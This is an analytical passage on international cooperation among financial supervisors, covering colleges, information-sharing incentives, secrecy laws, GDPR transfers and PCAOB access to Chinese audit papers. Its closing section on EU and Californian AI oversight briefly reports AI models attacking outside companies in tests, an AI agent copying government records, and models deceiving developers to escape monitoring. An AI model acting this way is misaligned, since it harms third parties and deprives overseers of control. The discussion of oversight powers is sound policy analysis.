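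FINMA, the Swiss supervisor, published a review of its supervision of Credit Suisse in December 2023. Between 2018 and 2022 it had carried out 108 on-site reviews at the bank, found 382 points that required action, and rated 113 of them as high or critical risks. FINMA concluded that it had used its powers fully and asked for stronger ones, including the power to fine banks. A supervisor reviewing its own conduct is likely to blame the law, but the figures suggest that a lack of information wasn't the main problem. Even if FINMA had shared every finding with its college, the host supervisors could not have forced the bank's head office to act on them.

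### What supervisors themselves report

The Basel Committee's two reports on colleges cover many more banks, but they rely on supervisors' opinions of their own work. For the 2015 report, supervisors gave 13 presentations about colleges that they ran or attended, and the Committee said it was not evaluating whether individual colleges were effective. The 2017 report used detailed surveys. In both, supervisors thought they were sharing more information than before, and home supervisors were generally more satisfied than hosts.

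A formal agreement does not guarantee that supervisors will share information. In one case described in the 2015 report, the home supervisor of a very large bank had confidentiality agreements with the hosts but was reluctant to share non-public information in the wider college, so most of what it gave them was already public. Several hosts eventually told it that the meetings added very little to their understanding, and it began to share more. The report also mentions rare cases in which authorities withheld information despite signed agreements to share it.

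The supervisors named several other obstacles:

- **Law.** Some laws forbid sharing certain information, and supervisors also hesitate when they only believe that a law forbids it.
- **Unclear requests.** Supervisors don't like to hand over information unless the other side explains why it needs it, and vague requests cause delays.
- **Staff.** Running a college takes a great deal of the home supervisor's time, especially if it also runs a crisis group.
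- **Different methods.** Supervisors define risks differently, use different accounting rules and work to different annual timetables.
- **Language and turnover.** Most of the colleges in the 2015 report worked in one language, and members found it hard to build trust when the people attending kept changing.

Hosts were also partly to blame. In the 2017 survey, most hosts believed they had useful information about preparing for a crisis and expected members to contribute it, but most also rated their own contribution as "limited" or none at all. Hosts that attended every second year or less often were also less satisfied with the college. The Basel Committee found that home supervisors did not always explain what they wanted from hosts, so some hosts may have said little because nobody had asked them a clear question.

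Better agendas and translations would solve some of these problems, but they would not help when a supervisor knows what information its colleagues need and has a reason to withhold it.

### Why a home supervisor may delay bad news

Suppose an Arden bank has a fifth of its deposits in Arden and the rest at its branch in Belmar. Its shareholders all live in Arden, and neither country insures deposits. Arden's supervisor learns that many of the bank's loans have gone bad. If it tells Belmar, Belmar will freeze the branch's assets and the bank will have to close at once, costing its depositors $1 billion.

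Arden could also stay silent for six months. The bank then has a 30% chance of recovering, in which case the depositors lose nothing and the shares are worth $500 million. It has a 70% chance of failing anyway, with losses of $2 billion, because it has taken more risks or made more bad loans in the meantime. The table gives the average result for each country, weighted by these chances.

| | Arden | Belmar | Both countries |
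|---|---|---|---|
| Tell Belmar now | $200 million loss | $800 million loss | $1,000 million loss |
| Wait six months | $130 million loss | $1,120 million loss | $1,250 million loss |

Waiting costs the two countries an extra $250 million in total, but it saves Arden $70 million. If the supervisor waits, Arden's depositors can expect to lose $280 million (70% of $400 million) and its shareholders can expect to gain $150 million (30% of $500 million). Arden comes out ahead by waiting because it receives the whole benefit of a recovery but bears only a fifth of the cost of a later failure.

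The result depends on who owns the bank and who has lent it money. If all the depositors lived in Arden, waiting would cost Arden $250 million more than telling Belmar immediately. If foreigners owned half the shares, Arden's expected loss from waiting would rise to $205 million, slightly more than its expected loss from telling Belmar immediately.

Arden may also worry that Belmar could discover the delay and stop sharing information or insist that Arden's banks use local subsidiaries. Arden would then speak up if it expected this to cost it more than $70 million. This concern restrains supervisors who deal with each other constantly, but it is weaker when the host is small. Arden may need very little from Belmar, just as Italy's supervisors would rarely need help from Bosnia's.

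A host supervisor can also have reasons to stay silent. If Belmar's supervisor discovers that a local subsidiary is weak, it may hope that the parent will send money before learning how weak it is. It may also fear that the parent, if told, will sell the subsidiary or withdraw what it can.

Katia D'Hulster, a banking specialist at the World Bank, examined these conflicts after the crisis. The first version of her paper, *Cross border banking supervision*, maps the cases in which home and host supervisors have different incentives to share information. The journal version, *Cross-border banking supervision* (D'Hulster 2012), argues that the crisis confirmed that supervisors ignore how their decisions affect financial stability in other countries. She was particularly concerned about host countries where foreign banks dominate the financial system. On this view, appeals for more trust will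 have limited effect, because a trustworthy supervisor can still harm another country by serving its own.

*Incentive Problems in Banking Supervision* (Schüler, 2003) reached a similar conclusion about the EU before the crisis. Schüler treated the supervisor as an agent working for its country's taxpayers. A single European supervisor would take losses in every member country into account, but he thought governments might not accept one. He therefore recommended clear cooperation agreements with penalties for supervisors that broke them. College agreements outside the EU still have no such penalties.

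### Do supervisors really wait longer?

Research by Beck and two co-authors on the financial crisis supports the prediction in the example. They used the price of insurance against a bank's default to measure how late supervisors had intervened in failing banks. A high price at the time of intervention meant that investors already thought the bank was very likely to fail, so the supervisor had probably acted late.

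According to Beck's summary of the results, supervisors intervened later in banks with more foreign assets and deposits, and earlier in banks with more foreign shareholders. Both findings fit the Arden example. But the price of insurance is an imperfect measure of delay, because investors may also worry more about international banks that are hard to understand or close down. The study also measured when supervisors acted, not when they told their foreign colleagues.

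A single international supervisor would remove the motive for delay but might create other problems. In a model by Beck and Wagner (2016), two countries gain most from supranational supervision when they are similar and bank failures in one do a lot of harm in the other. If the countries differ greatly, a common policy may suit neither.

Colliard (2013) models how banks respond to local and central supervision in *Optimal Supervisory Architecture and Financial Integration in a Banking Union*. In the model, the local supervisor is more lenient because it ignores some of the harm to other countries, but this leniency also gives banks less reason to hide information from it. The best arrangement may therefore combine the two, giving the central supervisor more influence when a bank's failure would do more damage across borders.

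### Cooperation agreements and bank risk

*The Economics of Supranational Bank Supervision* (Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner, 2022) is the broadest test of whether cooperation makes banks safer. It covers agreements among 93 countries, including memoranda on sharing information, supervisory colleges, agreements on managing crises and common supervisors. By 2013, about 12% of the possible pairs of countries (522 of 4,278) had at least one of these.

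The working-paper version, also called *The Economics of Supranational Bank Supervision*, follows 197 parent banks from 1995 to 2013. It tests whether a bank became more stable when a larger share of its foreign business was in countries whose supervisors had an agreement with its home supervisor. It compares each bank with its own average over the period and adjusts for the bank's size, capital and business, as well as for worldwide trends.

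They measured stability mainly with the Z-score, which shows how far a bank is from losing all its capital:

Z = (return on assets + capital as a share of assets) / standard deviation of return on assets

The standard deviation measures how much the bank's returns vary from year to year. A bank that earns 1% on its assets, has capital of 8% and has a standard deviation of 0.5% would score (1 + 8) / 0.5 = 18. Its returns would have to fall 18 standard deviations below their average to use up its capital.

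A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of business covered by agreements, a fairly large change among the banks in the sample, was associated with a 24% higher Z-score. With that increase, the example bank's score would rise from 18 to about 22. The improvement came mainly from safer assets rather than more capital. This makes sense because outsiders find it harder to judge a bank's loans than to read its capital ratio.

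Supervisors might sign agreements mostly with countries where banks are becoming safer anyway. To deal with this, Beck and colleagues also predicted cooperation from how similarly countries voted in the United Nations General Assembly, and the results held. This makes a causal effect more likely but doesn't prove it, since countries that vote alike may have other things in common that help their banks. The researchers also acknowledge errors in their data, and an agreement is weak evidence of how much information the supervisors exchanged under it.

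The effect was concentrated among the smaller international banks. The researchers found no similar benefit for the very largest ones, even though colleges matter most for them. They suggest that very complex banks are harder to supervise. Another possible reason is that a large group can move its risks to a country that the agreements don't cover.

### Moving risk to a third country

The same three economists tested this explanation in a study of where banks lend. One of their examples, Royal Bank of Scotland, had subsidiaries in nine countries. In 2008 Britain had a cooperation agreement with only one of those countries, Mexico. The following year Britain signed agreements covering Ireland, Poland and Romania, and the share of the bank's foreign subsidiaries' assets covered by agreements rose from 0.1% to 93%, excluding its subsidiary in Argentina. The bank then had more reason to take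 its risks in Argentina, where the supervisor had no agreement with Britain.

The working paper *Cooperation Externalities* (Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner, 2022) looked for this pattern in 113 banking groups. An agreement covered on average only 41% of the countries where the affected groups operated. The paper compared subsidiaries in the same country whose parents also came from the same country, so that local conditions were identical. Their groups differed in where else they did business, so new agreements covered more of the rest of some groups than of others. A one-standard-deviation increase in that coverage raised a subsidiary's lending by 20% on average, and the subsidiary also took on more debt relative to its capital.

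The published version, *Supervisory cooperation and regulatory arbitrage* (Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner, 2025), uses 268 agreements and extends the period to 2019. It estimates that this shifting distorted a country's foreign lending by 21% on average, and by more where supervision was weak. The extra lending isn't always harmful. Beck describes a further study in which firms in the countries that received it got better loan terms and invested more, and most of the loans went to sound borrowers.

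Banks shifted less risk to countries whose supervisors had their own agreement with the home supervisor or with the group's other hosts. This suggests that a college should include every country where the bank could take large risks, even if it does little business there now. But that would make the college larger, and supervisors share less in large groups. In the working paper, Beck and colleagues propose that two countries planning to cooperate should first consult supervisors in the other countries where their banks operate. A small host could then prepare for the extra risk even without a seat in the college.

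## Secrecy laws and limits on the use of shared information

A regulator that sends a client's bank records abroad can no longer control who sees them. The foreign regulator might pass them to its tax office, or a court might order it to release them. Authorities therefore agree beforehand on how the recipient may use shared records and how it must protect them. Their standard terms are enough for most requests, but personal data from Europe and audit papers in China each needed a separate agreement.

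### Secrecy laws and blocking laws

Many countries forbid banks from revealing their customers' affairs, mainly to protect the customers. Blocking laws instead protect the state's control over foreign investigations. France's 1968 blocking law forbids anyone from giving foreign authorities business documents for use as evidence unless a treaty or another law allows it. A French company that sends such documents directly to an American regulator may therefore commit an offence, while the French securities regulator can lawfully collect and send the same documents.

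In paragraph 6(b) of IOSCO's *Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding* (2002), signatories "represent that no domestic secrecy or blocking laws" should stop them from collecting the trading, account and ownership records listed in paragraph 7(b) or sending them to one another. A country can keep its secrecy laws as long as they make an exception for its regulator. In the earlier example, Belmar's banks can still hide the dentist's account from his creditors and the newspapers.

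The representation offers limited assurance because it describes only the law as it stands. A regulator can't stop its legislature from passing a new secrecy law, and the MMoU lets it refuse any request that would make it break the law. The representation also covers only the records in paragraph 7(b), so a country can sign the MMoU and still forbid the export of other business documents, including an auditor's working papers. IOSCO's *Enhanced Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding* (2016) extends the representation to audit papers, but only for the regulators that have signed it.

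### What the recipient may do with the records

Suppose Arden's regulator has received the bank statements of Quill, the dentist's company. Under paragraph 10(a), it may use them for the purpose stated in its request and for other purposes within the same general framework. It can bring its own case against the lawyer who paid for the shares, or help prosecutors to charge him. It can also pass the statements to a self-regulatory organisation, such as a stock exchange that polices its own members, if that body supervises the trading in question. The regulator must first make sure that the exchange will keep the statements confidential and won't use them to gain an advantage over competitors.

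The MMoU allows Arden to use the statements in public proceedings, so the dentist's name may lawfully appear in the newspapers. According to the SEC, signatories also agree to sharing with criminal authorities. Such sharing matters because insider dealing is a crime in many countries, and the securities regulator often lacks the power to prosecute it.

Any other use needs Belmar's consent. If the statements suggest that the lawyer also hid income from Arden's tax office, the regulator must ask Belmar before telling that office, since the request said nothing about tax. Under the EMMoU, Belmar's consent must be in writing. Without this rule, a request about one suspicious trade could give every department of a foreign government access to Belmar's bank records, and Belmar's legislators would have had good reason to keep those records secret.

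### When a court or legislature demands the material

Signatories also keep requests and any discussions about them confidential. Under the MMoU, Belmar may reveal Arden's request only if it needs to in order to carry it out, and only after consulting Arden. The EMMoU requires Arden's written consent.

Paragraph 11(b) makes an exception for a "legally enforceable demand". Imagine that Arden's parliament opens an inquiry into the takeover and orders the regulator to hand over Quill's bank statements. The regulator then has to:

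1. check that the order really is enforceable, since a letter from one member of parliament probably isn't
2. notify Belmar before complying
3. claim any exemption or privilege that Arden's law provides.

If those claims fail, the regulator may comply. The MMoU doesn't require officials to defy their own parliament or courts, and no voluntary agreement realistically could. Belmar's protection therefore depends largely on the exemptions in Arden's law.

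The US Securities Exchange Act lets the SEC withhold records it received from a foreign securities regulator if that regulator has stated in good faith that disclosure would break its own country's law. The SEC can use this exemption to refuse a journalist's freedom of information request, but not to withhold records from Congress or to disobey a federal court order in a case brought by the United States or the SEC.

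The MMoU does not provide for fines or compensation after a leak. Belmar could complain to the other signatories, but its most practical response would be to send Arden less information in future.

### Stricter terms for bank supervisors

Under the Basel Committee's Core Principles, a bank supervisor may use confidential information from a foreign supervisor only for supervision, and needs permission to show it to anyone else. EU banking law also limits passing information to ministries and to countries outside the EU.

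| Who wants the information | Securities regulators under the MMoU | Bank supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutors | May have it for the matter described in the request | Need the sending supervisor's permission |
| Finance ministry | Generally needs the sender's consent | Needs permission, and in the EU a reason connected with supervision or a failing bank |
| Authority in a third country | Generally needs the sender's consent | Needs permission, and EU supervisors also require equivalent secrecy rules |
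| Court or legislature with a binding order | May have it once the recipient has told the sender and claimed any exemptions | May have it, but the recipient should use all reasonable means to resist if the sender objects |

The difference follows from what securities regulators and bank supervisors exchange. Securities regulators mostly send records that they expect to use in a prosecution or a lawsuit, while bank supervisors also share unproven doubts about banks that are still open. Banks tell supervisors a lot without a formal order, and they would probably say less if anything they said could be passed to a prosecutor.

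These limits can slow criminal investigations. If Arden's supervisor tells Belmar's that a bank's managers ignored signs of money laundering, Belmar's supervisor needs Arden's permission to tell the local police. If Arden refuses, Belmar's prosecutors must start again with a formal request under a criminal-law treaty. The limits can also cause trouble in a crisis, when a finance ministry may have to decide over a weekend whether to rescue a bank. Supervisors need to settle beforehand what the ministry may see, which is one reason for including ministries in crisis management groups.

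### Personal data from Europe

In 2018 the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) complicated exchanges that the MMoU already allowed. It limits when regulators and companies can transfer personal data out of the European Economic Area (EEA), and evidence of insider dealing consists largely of personal data, such as names, bank accounts and phone records.

A European regulator can send the data freely if the European Commission has decided that the other country protects personal data adequately. Otherwise it normally needs "appropriate safeguards", including rights that the people concerned can enforce. The GDPR accepts an administrative arrangement between public authorities as a safeguard if it includes such rights and a data protection authority approves it. *EDPB Issues First Opinion on Administrative Arrangements Under the GDPR* (Ronco and Farmer, 2019) reports that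 the securities regulators were the first to obtain an opinion on such an arrangement.

IOSCO and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's securities agency, negotiated the text for their members. European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 4/2019 on the draft Administrative Arrangement* (2019) describes its main safeguards:

- **Purpose.** Authorities transfer data only when they need it for their regulatory work, and the recipient may not use it for anything incompatible with that work.
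- **Amount and time.** They send only accurate and relevant data, and keep it no longer than necessary.
- **Security.** The recipient restricts access to the data and reports any breach to the sender as soon as possible.
- **Individual rights.** People can ask whether a regulator has sent their data abroad, see it, and have mistakes corrected. The law may restrict these rights to protect an investigation.
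- **Onward sharing.** The recipient needs written consent and suitable assurances before passing data to an authority in another country, unless that authority has joined the arrangement or its country has adequate protection.
- **Redress.** Someone whose rights a regulator has violated can go to a court or another competent body.

If Belmar were in the EEA and Arden outside it, Belmar could still send the dentist's bank records under these terms. It could delay telling him while Arden investigated, so that he could not warn the lawyer. Arden could share the records with its prosecutors without fresh consent, because a prosecution is consistent with the original purpose. If Arden's parliament demanded the records, Arden would have to tell Belmar who was asking, for what data and on what legal basis, whereas the MMoU requires only a notice.

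The hardest problem was that the GDPR requires enforceable rights, but regulators' agreements aren't legally binding. The arrangement relies partly on courts in the recipient's country, so the dentist's chances of compensation in Arden would depend on Arden's law. It also relies on pressure from the sender, which must suspend transfers to a recipient that ignores the safeguards until the matter is resolved. An assessment group of signatories can recommend ending the recipient's participation. The Board accepted the arrangement in February 2019 on condition that national data protection authorities monitored it and stopped the transfers if the safeguards failed.

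The Ontario Securities Commission's *Notice of Administrative Arrangement for the Transfer of Personal Data* (2019) explains that signing the arrangement would let the Commission keep receiving information from European authorities. BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, calls the arrangement "required for the lawful exchange of data" with authorities outside the EEA in its *IOSCO administrative arrangement for the transfer of personal data* (2020). This slightly overstates the need for it, because the GDPR also permits transfers for important reasons of public interest, and its preamble mentions exchanges between financial supervisors. But data protection authorities read this exception narrowly, and a regulator that answers requests every week would rather sign the arrangement than justify each transfer separately.

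By the end of 2024, 63 IOSCO members had signed, 30 from the EEA and 33 from elsewhere. The MMoU then had 130 signatories, perhaps 100 of them outside the EEA, so only about a third of the non-EEA regulators had joined. Some of the rest didn't need to, because the Commission had already accepted their country's law as adequate. Others may seldom ask European regulators for information. IOSCO still runs workshops to persuade more of them to sign. In 2024 it also surveyed signatories for a second time on how they apply the safeguards, relying on them to report their own failings.

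### Audit papers in China

Negotiators solved the data protection problem within about a year of the GDPR taking effect because European regulators wanted to keep sharing information. In the dispute over Chinese audit papers, China's own law blocked the exchange, and its government wasn't sure it wanted the exchange at all.

The SEC's three requests to the Chinese regulator, described earlier, concerned particular companies that it suspected of fraud. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that Congress created in 2002, needed much wider access. It inspects the firms that audit companies with shares traded in the United States, reading the working papers from some of each firm's audits to see whether the auditors really checked the accounts. These inspections are routine and require no suspicion of wrongdoing, and American law requires them for foreign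 audit firms too.

Chinese rules limited foreign regulators' access to information. Under regulations from 2009, auditors of Chinese companies listed abroad had to keep their working papers in China, and foreign inspectors had to rely mainly on Chinese regulators. The papers might contain state secrets, especially if the client was a state-owned oil or telecommunications company. A revised securities law of 2020 barred foreign regulators from collecting evidence directly in China and barred anyone in China from sending documents about securities business out of the country without official approval.

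Chinese officials had some reason to worry about who else would receive the papers, because American law lets the PCAOB share inspection material with the SEC and, in some circumstances, with the Justice Department. In 2013 the PCAOB signed a memorandum with the China Securities Regulatory Commission and the finance ministry that covered documents for investigations but not for routine inspections. The PCAOB later complained that it didn't get enough cooperation even for investigations.

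### The threat of delisting

Congress acted after Luckin Coffee, a Chinese café chain listed in New York, disclosed in 2020 that staff had invented a large part of its sales. The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act became law that December and works in three steps:

1. The PCAOB determines that a foreign authority is preventing it from fully inspecting audit firms in a particular place.
2. The SEC identifies the companies that use those firms.
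3. If this continues for three years in a row, American exchanges and markets must stop trading the companies' shares.

The penalty falls on companies for something their government has done, as with the Basel Committee's sanction against badly supervised banks. In December 2021 the PCAOB made the required determination for both mainland China and Hong Kong. About 200 companies were at risk of losing their American listings, according to Accounting Today's *Top PCAOB audit watchdog issues fresh warning on China inspections*.

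The two sides reached an agreement on 26 August 2022, twenty months after the Act became law. The Accountant reported that the PCAOB alone would choose which firms and audits to inspect, without consulting the Chinese authorities. PCAOB chair Erica Williams said the agreement had "no loopholes and no exceptions" (Brasseur, 2022, *‘A step in the process’*). The Chinese regulator instead emphasised that the Americans would obtain the papers through Chinese regulators, who would also take part in interviews with auditors. Both descriptions could be true, because an official can deliver a file without choosing it or removing anything from it.

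The PCAOB tested the agreement straight away by sending inspectors to Hong Kong in September to examine eight audits at KPMG's mainland firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm. On 15 December it announced that it had received complete access, and it withdrew its determinations. In a statement reprinted by Caproasia, Williams warned that this was not a "clean bill of health" for the audit firms.

Her warning proved justified. In May 2023 the PCAOB reported serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits it had inspected, including all four by KPMG. In each of the seven, its inspectors thought the auditors hadn't gathered enough evidence to support their opinion on the accounts. That doesn't mean the accounts were false, and eight audits are too few to judge a whole country's auditors. The PCAOB also said high deficiency rates were not unexpected in a first inspection. Still, investors had relied on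 such audits for years while American inspectors were unable to check them.

The PCAOB extended its work in 2023 with a second round covering about a dozen Chinese companies, including NetEase, Tencent Music and the ride-hailing company Didi, Taipei Times (2023) reported. That November it fined three China-based firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million, according to PCAOB's *All International Updates*. Much of this money came from two PwC firms whose staff had shared answers to internal training tests, so the fines are weak evidence of what the working papers contained.

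### Why China changed its position

Williams said the access was "only possible because of the leverage Congress created". She had an interest in praising Congress, but the timing supports her claim. More than ten years of requests, talks and memoranda had led to slow deliveries in individual cases but no regular inspections. Full inspections began less than two years after the Act.

China's economic difficulties are another explanation. In 2022 its property market was in a slump, lockdowns were holding back business, and the shares of Chinese companies listed in New York had fallen sharply. That March the government announced that it supported overseas listings. It might have wanted to reassure foreign investors even without the Act. But the shares had fallen partly because investors feared delisting, so this explanation isn't independent of the threat.

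China may also have been more willing to open the files because its most sensitive companies were leaving American exchanges. Didi, whose data on passengers had worried the Chinese authorities, left the New York Stock Exchange in June 2022. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave too. The inspections only partly fit this explanation. The PCAOB said the first eight audits it inspected included those of large state-owned enterprises, and Didi was reportedly among the companies it chose the following year.

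The procedure probably helped too, since sending papers through Chinese regulators let Beijing say that no foreign authority was acting alone on its territory. But China had wanted its own regulators involved for years, so this explains the form of the agreement better than its timing.

China most likely moved when it did because of the threat, while the other factors made the terms easier to accept. Congress had stated exactly what it wanted, set a deadline and assigned the PCAOB to decide whether China had complied. Failing to meet an MMoU request had no comparable consequence. The threat was also credible because the companies couldn't easily replace American investors. The United States still needed China's cooperation, because American inspectors could not have entered a Chinese audit firm without the agreement that the threat produced.

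### The agreement in 2026

Congress shortened the period before a trading ban from three years to two in December 2022, and the PCAOB can make a new determination whenever it loses access. The PCAOB has continued to punish auditors in Hong Kong. In July 2025 it barred a firm over its work for Luckin Coffee and two other companies (Bloomberg Tax, *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day*, 2025). A year later it revoked another firm's registration for violations in six audits (Ho, *PCAOB issues first enforcement order since January*, 2026).

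American officials nevertheless doubt that China is keeping to the agreement. In February 2026 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, said new members of the PCAOB would look into suspicions that China was gaming it (Roland, 2026, *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*). Such suspicions are hard to settle from outside, because an inspector can see whether a file has arrived but may not know what someone left out of it before the inspection began.

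That October the PCAOB's new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) says he was the first PCAOB head to visit, and that he watched inspections in Shanghai and met the securities regulator's chairman and a deputy finance minister in Beijing. According to Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026), the American side insisted that it would not lower its standards for inspections in China and that cooperation still depended on continued full access.

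## What AI authorities can compel and pass to foreign counterparts

American inspectors gained access to Chinese audit papers because American law specified what they had to see and set a penalty for refusal. Most AI authorities have no comparable law. As of December 2026, among the bodies that oversee or test AI developers in Europe, the United States, Britain and China, only the European Commission clearly has both the power to demand detailed information about frontier models and legal permission to share it with foreign regulators.

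### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and puts extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises providers of general-purpose models through its AI Office. National authorities enforce the rules for most other AI systems, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. The Commission, not an Irish regulator, would therefore question the invented developer with a subsidiary in Dublin about its model.

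The AI Office could approach these companies only informally until 2 August 2026. After that date, "the office can compel", according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The Act gives it three increasingly severe powers.

The first power is to demand information. Article 91 of the Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, lets the Commission request the technical documents that a provider already has to keep, along with anything else it needs to assess whether the provider is complying. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information wanted, the deadline and the possible fines. A panel of independent scientists that advises the Commission can ask it to send a request.

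The second power is to test the model. Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model when the documents are insufficient or when it is investigating a systemic risk to the EU. It can ask for the source code or for access through an API (the connection other software uses to communicate with the model). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) set out the details in July. The Commission's evaluators may ask for the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), for access to the computers that run it, and for as much access as the company's own employees have. The Commission may also require the company to switch off logs that would record the evaluators' activity, so that the company can't learn which weaknesses they are looking for.

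The third power, under Article 93, is to require the provider to fix a problem, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the market.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that ignores an Article 91 request, gives a misleading answer or refuses access to its model. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with turnover of €30 billion could face a fine of up to €900 million. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there, so that the Commission has someone to send requests to.

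The Commission can put its own questions to the model, whereas a securities regulator can read a broker's records but can't rerun the trades. The Commission's powers over people and premises are weaker, because Articles 91 and 92 don't let it summon engineers for interviews or enter a laboratory. Mondaq describes a separate power in Article 75a to conduct interviews and inspect premises, but it applies to certain AI systems, such as products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

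The Commission can also use its powers under Articles 91 and 92 only for the purposes of EU law. It could not demand the invented developer's logs for an Australian official unless it had its own question about compliance or systemic risk. A securities regulator with the same restriction would fail IOSCO's fifth question, on whether it can help a foreign regulator when it has no interest of its own in the case. But an incident abroad will often raise a question under EU law too, because developers usually sell the same models in Europe.

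Huijts, a lawyer at Geradin Partners, argues that the Act generally does not cover internal research models or testing before release, so an incident in a controlled test might escape the rules. That would be a serious gap, since both OpenAI and Anthropic have admitted that their models attacked outside companies during tests. The Commission can reasonably ask about such an incident if the model was already on the market, or if the incident casts doubt on the safeguards for other models that were. A provider would have a better argument for refusing if the request concerned a model it had never released.

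### The first requests

The Commission used its new powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first letters to 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, but that was a Saturday, and Mätzler's firm represents model providers in the EU, so the earlier date is more likely.

According to Mondaq, one set of requests concerned safety and security, including how companies monitor their models after release and whether they use outside evaluators. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Euractiv that this was the first use of the enforcement powers but did not name the companies (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). In October she confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic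 and several Chinese firms were among them, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

Although the letters were titled "Simple request for information", companies had to answer them. Under Article 91, providers of general-purpose models must supply what the Commission asks for, and Article 101 allows a fine if they don't. Mondaq explains that the Act distinguishes simple requests, which a company need not answer, from requests by formal decision, but only for the AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly.

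The Commission was receiving information before it could fine anyone for withholding it. At the end of July, officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about recent hacking incidents before making the incidents public, as The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported. The Act already required providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show compliance, gives them between two and fifteen days to make a first report, depending on the harm.

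In November the Commission asked the two companies for more information. According to a report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about claims that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. An Australian or Canadian official would want answers to much the same questions.

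The Commission still depends heavily on the companies' own accounts. In an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk also describes, several organisations and researchers complained that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to become able to verify claims about computing power and test results, and to follow up its requests with evaluations and fines where necessary. Article 92 would let the Commission do much of this checking if it had enough skilled staff and computers.

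### Sending the answers outside the EU

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and everyone else who applies the Act to keep companies' information confidential, and it specifically protects trade secrets and source code. Its fifth paragraph, as the EU adopted it in 2024, makes an exception for foreign regulators. The Commission and the member states may exchange confidential information with a regulatory authority in another country on three conditions:

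- the exchange is necessary
- it follows any relevant international and trade agreements
- the two sides have a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection.

The implementing regulation bars the Commission from disclosing business secrets gathered for proceedings against a provider, "unless otherwise provided for" in the AI Act. Article 78 is part of that Act, so the Commission can lawfully send a developer's answers abroad under that article.

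Article 78 is much weaker than the MMoU, however. It permits the Commission to share information but doesn't require it to answer requests. A country without a confidentiality arrangement has to negotiate one first, as pairs of securities regulators did before 2002.

The term "regulatory authorities" may also exclude some of the bodies that most need the information. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models but is not a regulator, and much the same is true of the American government's testing centre. The Act doesn't define the term, so the Commission could read it broadly enough to include a government body that does a regulator's technical work. A developer that wanted to keep its documents from foreign bodies might challenge that reading in the EU's courts.

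Information that a foreign authority sends to the European Commission may reach the developer it concerns. Under the implementing regulation, a provider accused of breaking the Act can see the documents that the Commission relies on, with business secrets removed. A few of its outside lawyers and experts can normally see the whole file without redactions. The regulation excludes the correspondence and internal documents of "other competent authorities" from this access, which may cover foreign authorities, but the Commission can still disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement. A foreign authority would have to consider this before revealing a confidential source, such as an employee who had reported the developer.

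### Reports to American states

The most detailed American duties come from state law. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its section on incidents, which Counsel Stack reproduces, requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

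The report can be brief. California's form asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. The section doesn't let the Office demand the logs behind the report. The state's attorney general can issue subpoenas under other state laws, but only after opening an investigation.

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Most of the definition requires death, injury or a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. An incident like the Medicare case, in which an AI agent copied government records without hurting anyone, might not qualify.

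California may receive information that the EU doesn't about models that developers use internally. Large developers must send the Office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from these models. If Huijts is right about the scope of the EU's Act, the Commission might have no equivalent for a model that its developer never sells.

The Office or the attorney general may pass incident reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies", but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The section doesn't mention foreign authorities. It doesn't expressly forbid sharing with them, but a cautious official would probably treat the list as complete. The reports are also exempt from California's public records law, so a foreign government can't obtain them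 through a public records request.

Information could still reach foreign agencies indirectly in two ways. California may give a report to the federal government, and the section doesn't limit what federal officials do with it. In an emergency, the developer might have to warn a foreign agency directly, because the 24-hour rule refers to an appropriate authority "with jurisdiction" and isn't expressly limited to American ones, though California's legislators probably had the police and fire services in mind.

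From 2027 the Office must also produce an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed. Its figures will be anonymized and aggregated, so a foreign authority may learn from them that a type of incident is becoming more common, but not which company to ask about it.

California could stop receiving some reports. The Office may designate a federal reporting rule as equivalent to its own, and a developer could then comply with the federal rule instead, even if it doesn't require reports to the state. No suitable federal rule exists yet, but under a future one the information could go to the federal government, where other rules on sharing it would apply.

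Other states are following. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and annual independent audits begin in Illinois in 2028 under SB 315, according to a summary of the new laws by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. Connecticut has chosen a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection.

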